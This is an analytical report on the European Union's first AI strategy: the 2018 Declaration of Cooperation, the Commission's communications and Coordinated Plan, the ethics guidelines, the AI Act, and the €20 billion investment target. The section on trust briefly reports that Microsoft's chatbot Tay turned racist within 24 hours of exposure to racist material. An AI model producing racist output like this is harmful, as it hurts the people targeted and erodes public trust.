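# The European Union's first AI strategy: the 2018 communication, the Coordinated Plan and its 2021 review

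## The documents of 2018 and how they came about

The European Union's first common policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of three texts from 2018. The first, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), usually called the Declaration of Cooperation, is a voluntary statement that 24 member states and Norway signed in Brussels on 10 April. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the second, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), or the April communication for short, on 25 April. A communication is a policy paper that states the Commission's intentions and is not legally binding. The third text, the Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), followed on 7 December. It is also a communication, with an annex of joint actions for the Commission and national governments, and the Commission revised it in 2021.

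The policy rests on three ideas. Europe should have its own kind of AI, built around people and their rights. Public and private investment should reach a common target of €20 billion, which the Commission set in its two communications, though the Declaration does not mention it. Member states should coordinate their national plans, although no law requires them to.

### Where the policy came from

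The European Parliament acted first. Its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, made recommendations to the Commission. According to the Parliament's own summary, also titled *Civil law rules on robotics*, members asked for a directive, a type of EU law that governments must write into their national legislation. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself. It can request a proposal, and the Commission may decline but must give its reasons, as EUbusiness noted before the vote.

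On liability, the European Commission's April communication promised only guidance on how to interpret the existing Product Liability Directive and a report on possible gaps in the rules, both by mid-2019. According to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*, technology companies, employers and trade unions received the communication fairly well. The consumer organisation BEUC was less content and wanted more concrete action on liability and safety.

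A second origin is the Tallinn Digital Summit of 29 September 2017, which Estonia hosted while it held the rotating presidency of the Council, where national ministers meet. The annex to the December plan, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dates AI's high place on the Council's agenda from this summit, but the summit's own record gives little support for this. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas's conclusions, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Tallinn Digital Summit (29 September 2017)* (2017), mention AI only twice in several pages on digital government, cybersecurity, taxation and networks, and do not call for an AI strategy. Ratas named AI once alongside big data and blockchain, as a technology that industry should adopt faster, and once as a reason to improve access to data.

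That call came three weeks later from the heads of state and government. In its conclusions of 19 October, the European Council (2017) invited the Commission to put forward "a European approach to artificial intelligence by early 2018". AI was still a small part of a long text, sharing the eighth of nine items on a list of digital needs with blockchain. The leaders asked for "a sense of urgency" and a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards, but did not say what else would make the approach European.

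The economic motive was a gap in investment. Citing a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey, the European Commission's April communication estimated private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. By these estimates, North America invested five to six times as much as Europe, and Asia about three times as much. The North American range alone spans €6.5 billion, about twice Europe's highest estimate, so the ranking of the three regions is more reliable than any exact ratio. The figures also cover only one year and exclude public money.

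The Commission saw Europe's weakness in AI as one of investment and use rather than science. It counted 32 European institutions among the 100 most cited in AI research, against 30 American and 15 Chinese ones, and noted that Europe made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots. But in 2017 only a quarter of large EU companies and a tenth of small and medium-sized ones used big data analytics.

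### The Declaration of Cooperation

The governments signed the Declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, before the Commission had published its strategy. They agreed to work together in three areas: Europe's capacity in AI and its uptake, the effects on work and education, and the legal and ethical framework. The Declaration then lists fourteen more specific undertakings, most of them mild. In four, the signatories agree to "contribute" to something, such as a network of Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that help companies try out digital technology. In four others, they agree to exchange views or best practices. The firmest wording is a promise to "ensure that humans remain at the centre" of AI, but the Declaration sets no measure or date for this.

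The governments agreed only to "consider" allocating research, development and innovation funding to AI "as a matter of priority". The Declaration contains no funding amount, deadline or provision for outside checks. The signatories undertook to assess their own progress regularly.

Christian Djeffal, a legal scholar, nevertheless considered the 2018 agreement significant. In Verfassungsblog's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), he called it an "informal agreement" and compared it with the European Coal and Steel Community, the post-war union of heavy industries from which the EU grew. He argued that AI depends on data as steel depends on coal, and that cooperation in one field may spill over into another. The comparison is weakest on law because, as Djeffal pointed out, the coal and steel states created a supranational authority with its own powers, while the 2018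 signatories created no authority. He also observed that an agreement to exchange views on legal frameworks leaves each country some leeway.

Twenty-four of the EU's 28 members, which then included the United Kingdom, signed the declaration on 10 April 2018. Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania did not. A Commission official attributed the absence of Cyprus, Greece and Romania to procedure rather than real opposition, according to Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence*, whose headline already counted all 28. The European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that Romania, Greece and Cyprus joined in May 2018 and Croatia in July. The Commission could therefore write correctly in December that all member states and Norway had signed.

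The signatories also varied in rank. Slovenia sent its deputy prime minister, and Spain, Portugal and Malta sent ministers. Belgium sent a director general, while Italy and Austria had their deputy permanent representatives to the EU sign. The Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019) nevertheless refer to a "ministerial declaration".

### The April communication

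The Declaration's three areas reappeared fifteen days later, in nearly the same words, as the three aims of the April communication. According to Agence Europe, Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, told reporters on signing day that the governments had confirmed the three areas on which the Commission was already concentrating. The Commission thus had the governments' agreement on the three areas before it published its plans for each.

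The aims, as the European Commission set them out in April, were:

- to boost the EU's technological and industrial capacity and the uptake of AI across the economy, in companies and public bodies alike;
- to prepare for the socio-economic changes that AI brings about;
- to ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework, the heading under which the Commission announced ethics guidelines.

In its communication of 7 December, the European Commission summed up the capacity aim as "increasing public and private investments in AI". This made investment the aim, when in April it had been one of several means. The annex of the same day keeps the April wording.

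Under its socio-economic aim, the European Commission named three tasks for skills and jobs: to give everyone basic digital skills, to help workers whose jobs automation would change or remove, and to train and keep more AI specialists. It cited at least 350,000 vacancies for computing professionals, which had risen to more than 600,000 in the December text. For 2018 it promised retraining schemes for occupations at risk of automation, supported by the European Social Fund, which was already putting €2.3 billion into digital skills over 2014–2020. It also planned pilots to predict future training needs, a foresight report on AI in education and an expert report on the labour market. It would offer students and recent graduates traineeships in advanced digital skills, and invite employers and unions to include AI in their joint work. The Commission also intended to widen the European Globalisation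 Adjustment Fund, which then helped workers who lost their jobs when production moved abroad, to cover redundancies from digitisation and automation. In December it added support for master's and doctoral programmes in AI, and said it wanted governments to make better use of the "blue card", the EU work permit for highly skilled foreigners. Nearly all of these measures are funding, study or encouragement. The Commission wrote that member states "are responsible for labour and education policies", and that its own measures were there to support them.

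### What counted as AI

In April, the European Commission defined AI as systems that show "intelligent behaviour", in that they examine their environment and act, with a certain autonomy, in pursuit of particular goals. Such systems may be pure software, such as a search engine or a voice assistant, or built into hardware, such as a drone or a self-driving car.

The Commission's definition of AI is broad, as its own everyday examples show. Both the April and the December texts mention blocking email spam. A spam filter examines incoming mail (its environment), moves some of it to another folder (an action) without asking anyone (some autonomy) and keeps unwanted messages away (a goal). But a filter that merely compares each sender with a fixed list of blocked addresses does these things too. Only the words "intelligent behaviour" might exclude it, and the Commission did not explain them,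 so the definition is to that extent circular.

The smart thermostat example comes from the December communication, where the European Commission wrote that such a device can cut energy bills by up to 25% by analysing a household's habits and adjusting the temperature. It easily fits the definition of AI, but an old mechanical thermostat almost fits too, since it senses the temperature of a room and switches the boiler on and off unattended. Only the smart thermostat learns from data, which the definition does not require. In the April communication, the Commission wrote that "many" AI technologies need data to improve, which allows for others that do not.

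In 2018 this breadth caused no legal problems, since nobody's rights or duties depended on the definition. It matters more for investment targets, which become imprecise because a large share of ordinary software could count as AI.

### The mandate, the plan and their legal force

In April 2018 the Commission announced that it would seek a coordinated plan with the member states by the end of the year. On 28 June the heads of state and government invited it to work with member states on such a plan, building on its recent communication. This mandate is one sentence at the end of a paragraph on the data economy in the European Council's *Réunion du Conseil européen (28 juin 2018)* (2018). The Commission could then present the plan as a response to the leaders' request, though it had proposed the plan itself.

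Officials from the member states, Norway, Switzerland and the Commission drafted the plan between June and November. The communication of 7 December is a nine-page overview, and the plan itself is in the annex. The plan mainly covers actions for 2019 and 2020, but the European Commission expected it to continue, possibly until 2027. National AI strategies were central to it.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Wording on national policies or strategies |
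|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2018 | Declaration of Cooperation | Signatory governments | "where needed review and modernise national policies" |
| 25 April 2018 | April communication | Commission | "Every Member State is encouraged to have an AI strategy" |
| 7 December 2018 | Coordinated Plan, communication | Commission | Member states without a strategy "are encouraged to develop" one by mid-2019 |
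| 7 December 2018 | Coordinated Plan, annex | Commission, after joint drafting | "all Member States are encouraged to put in place" strategies by mid-2019 |
| 18 February 2019 | Council conclusions | National ministers | The Council "encourages" strategies by mid-2019 |

The annex uses stronger wording in one place, where the European Commission wrote that all member states "need to put in place" national strategies, in line with the intentions they had expressed in the Declaration. The Declaration contains no such intention. Its signatories agreed only to review national policies "where needed" and to exchange views on research agendas and strategies. A few lines later, the annex leaves the form, contents and governance of each strategy "up to each Member State to decide".

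The 2018 texts could not compel a government, because they are not regulations, directives or decisions, the acts through which the EU binds its members. The Commission described the signing of the Declaration as "voluntary". Conclusions of the European Council carry political weight, but the European Council does not make laws. A government that published no strategy by mid-2019 would therefore have broken no rule, and the Commission would have had no grounds to take it to court.

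The division of powers explains only part of this. In education the EU may support what governments do but may not harmonise their laws, and much of labour policy is also national. But the EU can legislate for the single market, and the Parliament had asked in 2017 for a directive on that legal basis. The General Data Protection Regulation, a binding law, began to apply one month after the April communication. On AI, the Commission chose in 2018 to examine first whether the existing rules were sufficient.

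In April 2021, the European Commission presented the 2021 review, a revised version of the Coordinated Plan, in the same package as its proposal for the AI regulation that became the AI Act. Like the original, the revised plan was a policy paper that governments were free to follow or not.

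## What "European" AI meant

The annex to the Coordinated Plan has the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Made in Europe" in its title. The phrase, which the Commission had not used in the April communication, combines three claims:

- AI should respect the EU's values and fundamental rights.
- Europeans should develop AI themselves and depend less on buying it from abroad.
- Respect for these values will help European AI to sell, because people prefer technology they trust.

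### Values and place of origin

In April 2018, the European Commission based the values behind "European" AI on two legal texts. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights as the Union's foundations. The Charter of Fundamental Rights brings together people's personal, civic, political, economic and social rights. Few of these values are peculiar to Europe, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set the EU apart in 2018. If a bank's software rejects a loan application without human involvement, the GDPR entitles the applicant to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. It also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions.

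The case for building AI in Europe rested on a fear of dependence. The Commission warned in April that without more investment, the EU risked "being a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". In the December annex, it called the alternative "strategic autonomy", a term it used once and did not define. Autonomy could mean that Europe owns its AI companies, makes its own chips or merely has a choice of suppliers, and these would differ greatly in cost. The Commission was more specific only about chips. Its December communication mentions a project to create low-power processors, which it considered key to an "independent" European ecosystem in chip design.

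AI can respect European values without coming from Europe. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and an American firm can comply with it as well as a French one. A recruitment tool built in Europe can discriminate. The Commission offered to cooperate on ethics with all countries "willing to share the same values".

Christian Djeffal, writing in Verfassungsblog on the day of the April communication, saw cooperation as the European element. He contrasted the Declaration of Cooperation with Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, China's plan to lead by 2030 and Theresa May's wish to make Britain a world leader. The Declaration's signatories wanted to connect countries, research centres and policy areas, and he hoped that shared ethical and legal frameworks and "human-centricity" would become the core of a European position.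 The December annex only partly fits this reading. It includes much cooperation, but its stated ambition is for Europe to become "the world-leading region" for cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI, which resembles the language Djeffal had contrasted with the Declaration.

### Human-centric AI and ethics by design

In December, the European Commission defined human-centric AI as an approach that "places people at the centre of the development of AI", and attributed it to the April strategy. But the April strategy uses the term only once, in the section on skills, where the Commission described investment in people whose jobs may change or disappear as a cornerstone of a "human-centric, inclusive approach to AI". By December the term described the whole policy, and the annex also used it for a field of research that the EU might fund.

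None of these uses gives a test for whether a particular system is human-centric. The Commission came closest when it listed what AI needs to gain trust. AI should be predictable, responsible and verifiable, respect fundamental rights and follow ethical rules, and humans should understand how it makes decisions. In April the Commission had put this last demand more cautiously, asking that humans be able to understand "(the basis of)" a system's actions. Knowing which factors counted in a decision is easier than following the whole computation. The Commission also promised to fund research into explainable AI, which suggests that it did not consider the problem solved.

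The annex defines "ethics by design" in two ways. In the section on research, the European Commission wrote that developers should implement "ethical and legal principles" from the beginning of the design process, on the basis of the GDPR, compliance with competition law and the absence of bias in data. The definition in the section on regulation covers only "ethical principles". The broader definition includes duties that companies already had, such as complying with competition law.

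Under ethics by design, a developer of software that ranks job applicants, for example, would check before training the system whether it is allowed to use the applicants' data and whether past hiring decisions favoured men. A developer who waits for complaints may find the bias hard to remove from the finished product.

The Commission intended to apply ethics by design through research funding. In one passage of the annex, it says it will "explore" how to introduce the principle into relevant calls for proposals, and in a later one that it will "firmly respect and anchor" it there. The principle would reach only those who applied for EU research money. The annex pairs it with "security by design", which covers cybersecurity and the protection of victims but also "the facilitation of law enforcement activities". The Commission did not discuss how the two principles may conflict when the police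 want access to data that a developer has designed a system to protect.

### Trust as a competitive advantage

The Commission did not set out its commercial argument step by step, but the argument needs four premises:

1. People and companies will not use AI widely unless they trust it.
2. Ethical principles and legal protection create this trust.
3. Demand for trustworthy AI favours European suppliers over foreign ones.
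4. The extra sales are worth more than the cost of following the rules.

The European Commission wrote in December that trust is "necessary for societies to accept and use AI". It cited no survey or adoption figures for this. Its evidence was two bad outcomes: echo chambers, in which people receive only information that matches their opinions, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which turned racist within 24 hours of exposure to racist material. These cases show why people might distrust AI, but not that distrust was keeping them from using it. The same communication gives other reasons for slow uptake, including that small companies did not know how to apply AI and that start-ups lacked resources and talent. The Commission's everyday examples of AI, such as spam filters and digital assistants, had spread before the EU had any ethics guidelines for AI.

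The main evidence that rules create trust was the GDPR, which the Commission called "a major step for building trust" in April, before anyone could have observed its effect. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the Commission's expert group, called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. His op-ed was carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. One reply is that people trust lifts and medicines in the sense of relying on them, and that product rules help to justify this reliance. This reply addresses faults in a machine better than it addresses the intentions of the company that runs it, which were Metzinger's concern.

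The premise about European suppliers is the weakest. A rule that applies to everyone who sells in Europe gives European companies no advantage at home, since their competitors have to meet it too. Abroad, it helps only if customers care about European standards and foreign rivals do not already meet them. The Commission's best answer was to promote the EU's safety standards in international bodies, which could give companies that already met them a head start, but only if other countries adopted the standards. The Commission's wording became more cautious during 2018. In April it wrote that the EU's approach "creates a competitive edge", and in the December annex that leadership in ethics "has the potential to become a competitive advantage".

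Metzinger nevertheless defended the idea. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education, he called the basic European idea exactly right. He thought Europe had already lost to China and the United States in some areas of technology. But if technology from those countries is ethically unreliable, he argued, ethically trustworthy technology could become Europe's unique selling point. His version of the argument is more convincing than the Commission's because he makes the advantage conditional on competitors remaining less trustworthy.

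The Commission did not estimate the cost of compliance. In 2018 it had little to estimate, because it had not proposed any new obligations. Cost became a serious objection with the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk AI systems. Settling the question would require comparing compliance costs with the sales that companies gain from trust, which the Commission's texts do not do.

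### What "safety" covered

In the 2018 texts, safety meant mainly product safety. EU rules on machinery, radio equipment, toys and medical devices already covered a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. In April, the European Commission raised the problem that advanced robots and connected devices with AI "may act in ways that were not envisaged" when they first went into operation. Manufacturers can hardly test for such behaviour in advance.

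The same difficulty affects liability. Under the Product Liability Directive of the time, a producer had to compensate consumers for damage caused by a defective product, even if the producer had not been negligent. If a robot injures someone after learning from its surroundings for two years, it is unclear whether the robot was defective when the producer sold it. The Commission set up an expert group on such questions.

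In December the European Commission distinguished three aspects of security, namely the use of AI by the security sector, the protection of AI from attacks, and the abuse of AI for malicious purposes. On weapons, it restated the EU's position that humans must keep control over decisions to use lethal force. In its April communication, the Commission had traced bias, a separate concern, to the data used in training.

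The two communications and the annex do not discuss the risk that much more capable systems might escape human control. The passage on unforeseen behaviour comes closest, but it is about a possible gap in product rules. A footnote to the April text lists the Asilomar AI principles, a 2017 set that includes advice on far more advanced AI, as one of several models for the ethics guidelines. The Commission wanted to keep the debate close to existing technology. It complained that many discussions of AI rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions", and promised to benchmark what systems could do. It announced no work on how to respond if capabilities grew quickly.

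### How little law the Commission promised

In April 2018, the European Commission called the EU's existing rules "strong and balanced". Besides the liability guidance and the report on legal gaps, both due by mid-2019, it promised ethics guidelines and said it would review existing laws "if necessary". None of this would have imposed new obligations on companies. But the Commission left room to go further by describing self-regulation as "a first set of benchmarks" and writing that public authorities must ensure that the legal framework respects fundamental rights.

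In the December annex, the European Commission suggested that the law might oblige businesses in security-relevant fields, such as banks or producers of radioactive materials, to use certain AI products in the public interest.

The report on safety and liability appeared in February 2020, more than half a year late. In 2022 the Commission went beyond guidance and proposed a new Product Liability Directive that explicitly covers software. The EU adopted it in 2024. The Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to sue over damage from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

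### The expert group and "ethics washing"

The Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write the ethics guidelines. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social environment. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* adds that the document has seven key requirements and an assessment list for checking them. The requirements are human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. They were voluntary, but far more specific than anything in the 2018 texts.

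Metzinger considered the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best document in the world on the subject. He accused industry of "ethics washing", meaning organising ethical debates to delay effective regulation. According to slides by Metzinger (2019) for an event at the European Parliament, the group had 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four of the 52 were philosophers. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* praised the guidelines as refreshingly concrete, but objected that they did not completely rule out any use of AI, and blamed industry for this. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. The final version omitted passages the two had drafted together.

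Companies were the largest group, which supports part of the charge. But with 44% of the seats they could not have outvoted the other members combined, and the seat count does not show who removed what. The prediction that ethics would take the place of law proved wrong when the Commission proposed binding rules two years later, though the charge is harder to dismiss as a claim about delay.

### From guidelines to the AI Act

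The decision to legislate came after the 2018 texts. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised a law on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. Within that time, on 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a consultation document that proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses. Two ethicists from the expert group criticised it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They reported disappointment among many members and accused the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts.

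The proposal for the AI Act followed in April 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, describes an approach based on whether risk is unacceptable, high or limited. The Parliament and the Council then made changes, including a chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024.

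The 2018 texts contributed the expert group and much of the vocabulary. Several of the group's requirements, such as human oversight, robustness, transparency and data governance, became legal duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act. But the 2018 texts contain no risk categories, list of banned practices or fines. Later political decisions added these, and without those decisions the review of existing law could have ended in a few amendments to product rules. The Commission's view of existing law also changed, and its current page on the Act, *AI Act*, describes existing legislation as "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI. The Act also draws the red lines that AlgorithmWatch had found lacking in the guidelines, and now prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

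### The Action Plan of 2025 and the Act today

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) repeats the three claims of 2018 but puts more weight on building AI in Europe. It still calls for "trustworthy and human centric AI" and a "distinctive approach". But the Commission now uses strategic autonomy, which got only a passing mention in 2018, to justify "gigafactories" (computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each), and extends it to the design and production of chips. The Commission also wants public buyers to favour European suppliers in critical sectors, which would help European companies directly, whether or not customers trusted them more.

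The trust argument is firmer than in December 2018. The Commission calls the safety and quality that the AI Act is meant to ensure "a selling point for European providers". In the same chapter, however, it treats the Act as a possible burden, promising to make compliance easier, especially for smaller companies, and asking businesses where uncertainty about the rules is holding back AI. The plan also introduces artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human capabilities across diverse tasks. The Commission discusses it in the chapter on computing, as a goal that requires more processors and capital.

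The EU has since amended the Act. The Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as software used in recruitment or credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament notes that one reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were not ready. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real, since they postpone the demands on high-risk systems without solving the problem.

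Other parts of the Act are already in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The newest prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

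## The €20 billion investment target

Under the common investment target, governments and companies in the EU were to invest €20 billion in AI by the end of 2020, and later a similar amount every year. Only a small part was to come from the EU budget, and the rest depended on national governments and companies.

### The arithmetic of April 2018

The calculation started from the European Commission's estimate, in its April communication, that public and private spending on AI research and development (R&D) in the EU was €4–5 billion in 2017. The Commission had no direct figures for AI, so it took data on R&D spending in information and communication technologies (ICT) and assumed that about 13% of this went to AI, because that was roughly AI's share of its own ICT research budget since 2014. This implies that total ICT R&D spending was about €31–38 billion.

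The 13% share is the weak step in the estimate because it describes only EU grants. Companies accounted for about €4 billion of the result, and they may divide their research budgets quite differently. A share of 10% would have given an estimate of €3–4 billion, and 20% would have given €6–8 billion. The Commission considered its figure for companies consistent with McKinsey's findings, although the McKinsey range it cited for 2016 went up only to €3.2 billion.

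From this baseline the Commission reached €20 billion as follows:

1. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020, would provide around €1.5 billion for AI over 2018–2020, or €500 million a year.
2. Through existing partnerships with industry, for example in robotics and big data, this money would trigger another €2.5 billion.
3. If member states and the rest of the private sector made "similar investment efforts", total investment would grow to around €7 billion a year.
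4. Three years at €7 billion make €21 billion, or "more than EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020".

Some copies of the communication appear to give "2018-2031" as the period for the Horizon 2020 money. The period is 2018–20, and the "31" is a footnote number.

The first two steps add up to €4 billion, a fifth of the target. The rest depends on the third step's condition that governments and companies make a "similar" effort. The Commission did not explain what "similar" meant or how much each group should contribute.

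The target was also less ambitious than it sounds. Flat spending of €4–5 billion a year would have produced €12–15 billion in three years, so the EU needed an extra €5–8 billion. Annual growth of 15–28%, depending on the baseline, would have been enough and would have brought annual spending to about €8 billion in 2020.

The Horizon 2020 money was also only partly new. The programme had invested around €1.1 billion in AI over 2014–2017, or €275 million a year, and at that rate it would have spent about €825 million over the next three years. The Commission described the increase as "around 70%", though its rounded figures give about 80%.

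### How the target changed

The target for the years after 2020 exists in three versions. The latest is in *What gets measured gets managed*, published in October 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries.

| Text | Target | Smallest effort that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| April communication, 2018 | "more than EUR 20 billion per year over the following decade" | More than €200 billion over ten years |
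| Annex to the Coordinated Plan, December 2018 | An increase "progressively to EUR 20 billion per year" during the next decade | €20 billion in one year, after a gradual rise |
| OECD, 2025 | €20 billion a year by 2030 | €20 billion in 2030 |

The word "progressively" allowed for much less total investment. If investment had risen in a straight line from €8 billion in 2020 to €20 billion in 2030, the total for the decade would have been about €146 billion. This would have satisfied the December wording but fallen more than €50 billion short of the April one.

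The kind of investment covered by the target also changed. In April, the European Commission presented the €20 billion as an increase in "this investment", meaning the research and development spending mentioned in the previous sentence. In the December annex, it referred to investment in AI generally. A company's purchase of an AI system for its warehouse involves no research, so it could count under the December wording but not the April wording.

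The EU budget had its own target, equal to 5% of the €20 billion. For 2021–2027 the Commission proposed spending at least €1 billion a year on AI through Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, and the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the use of digital technology. This target is much easier to check than the €20 billion one, because the Commission manages both programmes.

### The estimates for 2018–2020

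The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house scientific service, ran a monitoring project called AI Watch that estimated investment in the 27 current member states. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-ambitie op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2024), the Dutch edition of an audit of the EU's AI policy, reproduces its estimates of €8.2 billion in 2018, €12.5 billion in 2019 and €16 billion in 2020. These total €36.7 billion, almost twice the target.

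These figures are at the upper end of AI Watch's range. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper by Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), gives the range for 2020 as €12.7–16 billion, up 20–28% from 2019. Even at the lower end, 2019 and 2020 together would total more than €22 billion. The estimates also exclude the United Kingdom, which was still a member when the Commission set the target.

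By AI Watch's count, the EU comfortably met its target for 2018–2020. It is much less clear that it did so by the April count. AI Watch's figure for 2018 is nearly double the Commission's baseline for 2017, and investment is unlikely to have grown that fast. The figure is probably higher because AI Watch used a broader model, based on national accounts, that covered more than research. AI Watch did not repeat the calculation with the 13% share, so its results cannot be compared directly with the €4–5 billion.

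### The OECD's estimate for 2023

Fonteneau and colleagues went further in the same direction. Their paper is not fully independent of the Commission, since two of its authors worked in the Commission's AI Office and the EU partly funded it, but it sets out its assumptions and their weaknesses in detail.

The method has two steps. The first is to take total spending on a category, such as software, mainly from national accounts. The second is to multiply this total by an "AI intensity coefficient", an estimate of how much of the spending relates to AI. The corrected version of October 2025 gives these results for 2023:

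| Category | Main basis for AI's share | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Average of AI's shares of patents and of scientific publications | €33.4 billion | €89.8 billion |
| Data and equipment (hardware, software, databases, telecommunications) | AI patents compared with ICT patents | €95.4 billion | €224.1 billion |
| Skills (pay of ICT specialists and university teachers, company training) | University places in AI compared with the number of ICT specialists | €105.3 billion | No estimate |
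| Other intellectual property (organisation, brand, design) | AI's share of patents | €22.9 billion | No estimate |

The EU total is €257 billion, within a range of €220–294 billion, and about 73% of it is private. In the two categories that the paper compares across countries, the EU invested about 41% as much as the United States. According to the paper, differences in what can be patented matter particularly for such comparisons.

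The coefficient for Germany, 8.8%, is the average of AI's shares of German patents (2.5%) and German scientific publications (15.1%). Applying it to total R&D investment of roughly €123 billion gives the paper's figure of €10.8 billion for AI. Using patents alone would have given about €3 billion, and using publications alone more than €18 billion.

The method can produce impossible results for smaller countries. The paper counts AI patents and ICT patents separately, and Lithuania had four AI patents for every three ICT patents. Its coefficient for data and equipment is therefore 1.33, which would mean that Lithuania invested a third more in AI software than in all software. Slovenia had no AI patents and no recorded university places in AI, so its estimated total is €69 million, compared with €512 million for Malta.

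The largest single item is the pay of ICT specialists, at €101 billion. Fonteneau and colleagues had no count of how many of these specialists work on AI, so they estimated the share from the number of places on university courses with AI content. By this method, 57% of Romania's ICT specialists work on AI. The method also counts all of their pay as investment, whereas national accounts would include only the part spent on creating software. Fonteneau and colleagues defend this by arguing that AI is still immature and developing fast.

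A check of the results used a second set of coefficients that relied less on patents. The EU total fell by only 6%, but some countries' figures changed far more. Romania's rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion. The check gives some support to the EU total, but only if one accepts the broad definition of investment, which both calculations used.

### Whether the target was met

The OECD wrote that the €20 billion target was "largely met" in 2023, which is an odd way to describe a result almost thirteen times as high. The gap is mostly due to definitions. The OECD counts more kinds of spending than the target was set for, which makes the target far easier to reach. If a company spends €1 million on AI research, €2 million on servers and software for AI, and €3 million on the staff who run them, it has invested €1 million under the April wording and €6 million under the OECD's method.

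The EU also meets the target on research spending alone, at €33.4 billion. But the OECD's research figure is not comparable with the April baseline either. Fonteneau and colleagues report that AI research spending grew by 12.7% between 2019 and 2023, so it must have been about €30 billion in 2019. That exceeds the total the Commission had wanted over three years and is at least six times its estimate for 2017. By the OECD's method, spending on data and equipment alone had reached roughly €20 billion by 2015, so the EU was already meeting the annual target three years before the Commission set it.

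The OECD's estimates are useful for comparing categories of spending and, with care, countries. But they are poor evidence that the 2018 strategy raised investment, because the target and the result are based on different measures.

### The auditors' findings on money

In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU money is spent and whether EU policies work, published special report 08/2024, its first audit of the Commission's contribution to AI in Europe. The Court examined how the Commission had coordinated the 2018 and 2021 plans, the facilities and capital it had funded for companies, and its spending on AI research from 2014 to 2022. The Court did not cover measures on skills or analyse the text of the AI Act.

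The auditors reviewed the Commission's internal documents and data and interviewed its staff. They also surveyed the 27 national authorities responsible for AI policy, 20 of which replied, and interviewed three of them. To see what became of research results, they studied ten completed Horizon 2020 projects and visited four. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole programme, but the findings on the investment target do not depend on them. For those findings, the auditors compared the EU's plans with the Commission's own rules on policymaking, an OECD recommendation on AI, and the American and British plans.

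The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had no documented assessment to justify the €20 billion target or its split between public and private investment. The Commission had not specified how to measure progress, and the plans contained no other targets for results. It also did not revise the amount in 2021, although by then its own researchers had better estimates of investment worldwide. In its summary, the court called the targets "too vague and outdated" and contrasted their lack of ambition with the aim of a globally competitive AI sector.

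As evidence, the auditors noted that the investment gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to more than €10 billion. This is correct in euros, but the ratio hardly changed. On a comparable basis, American investment grew from €9.1 billion to €21.2 billion, and the EU invested about half as much in both years. European investment would have had to grow much faster to close the gap, and the 2018 target did not require that.

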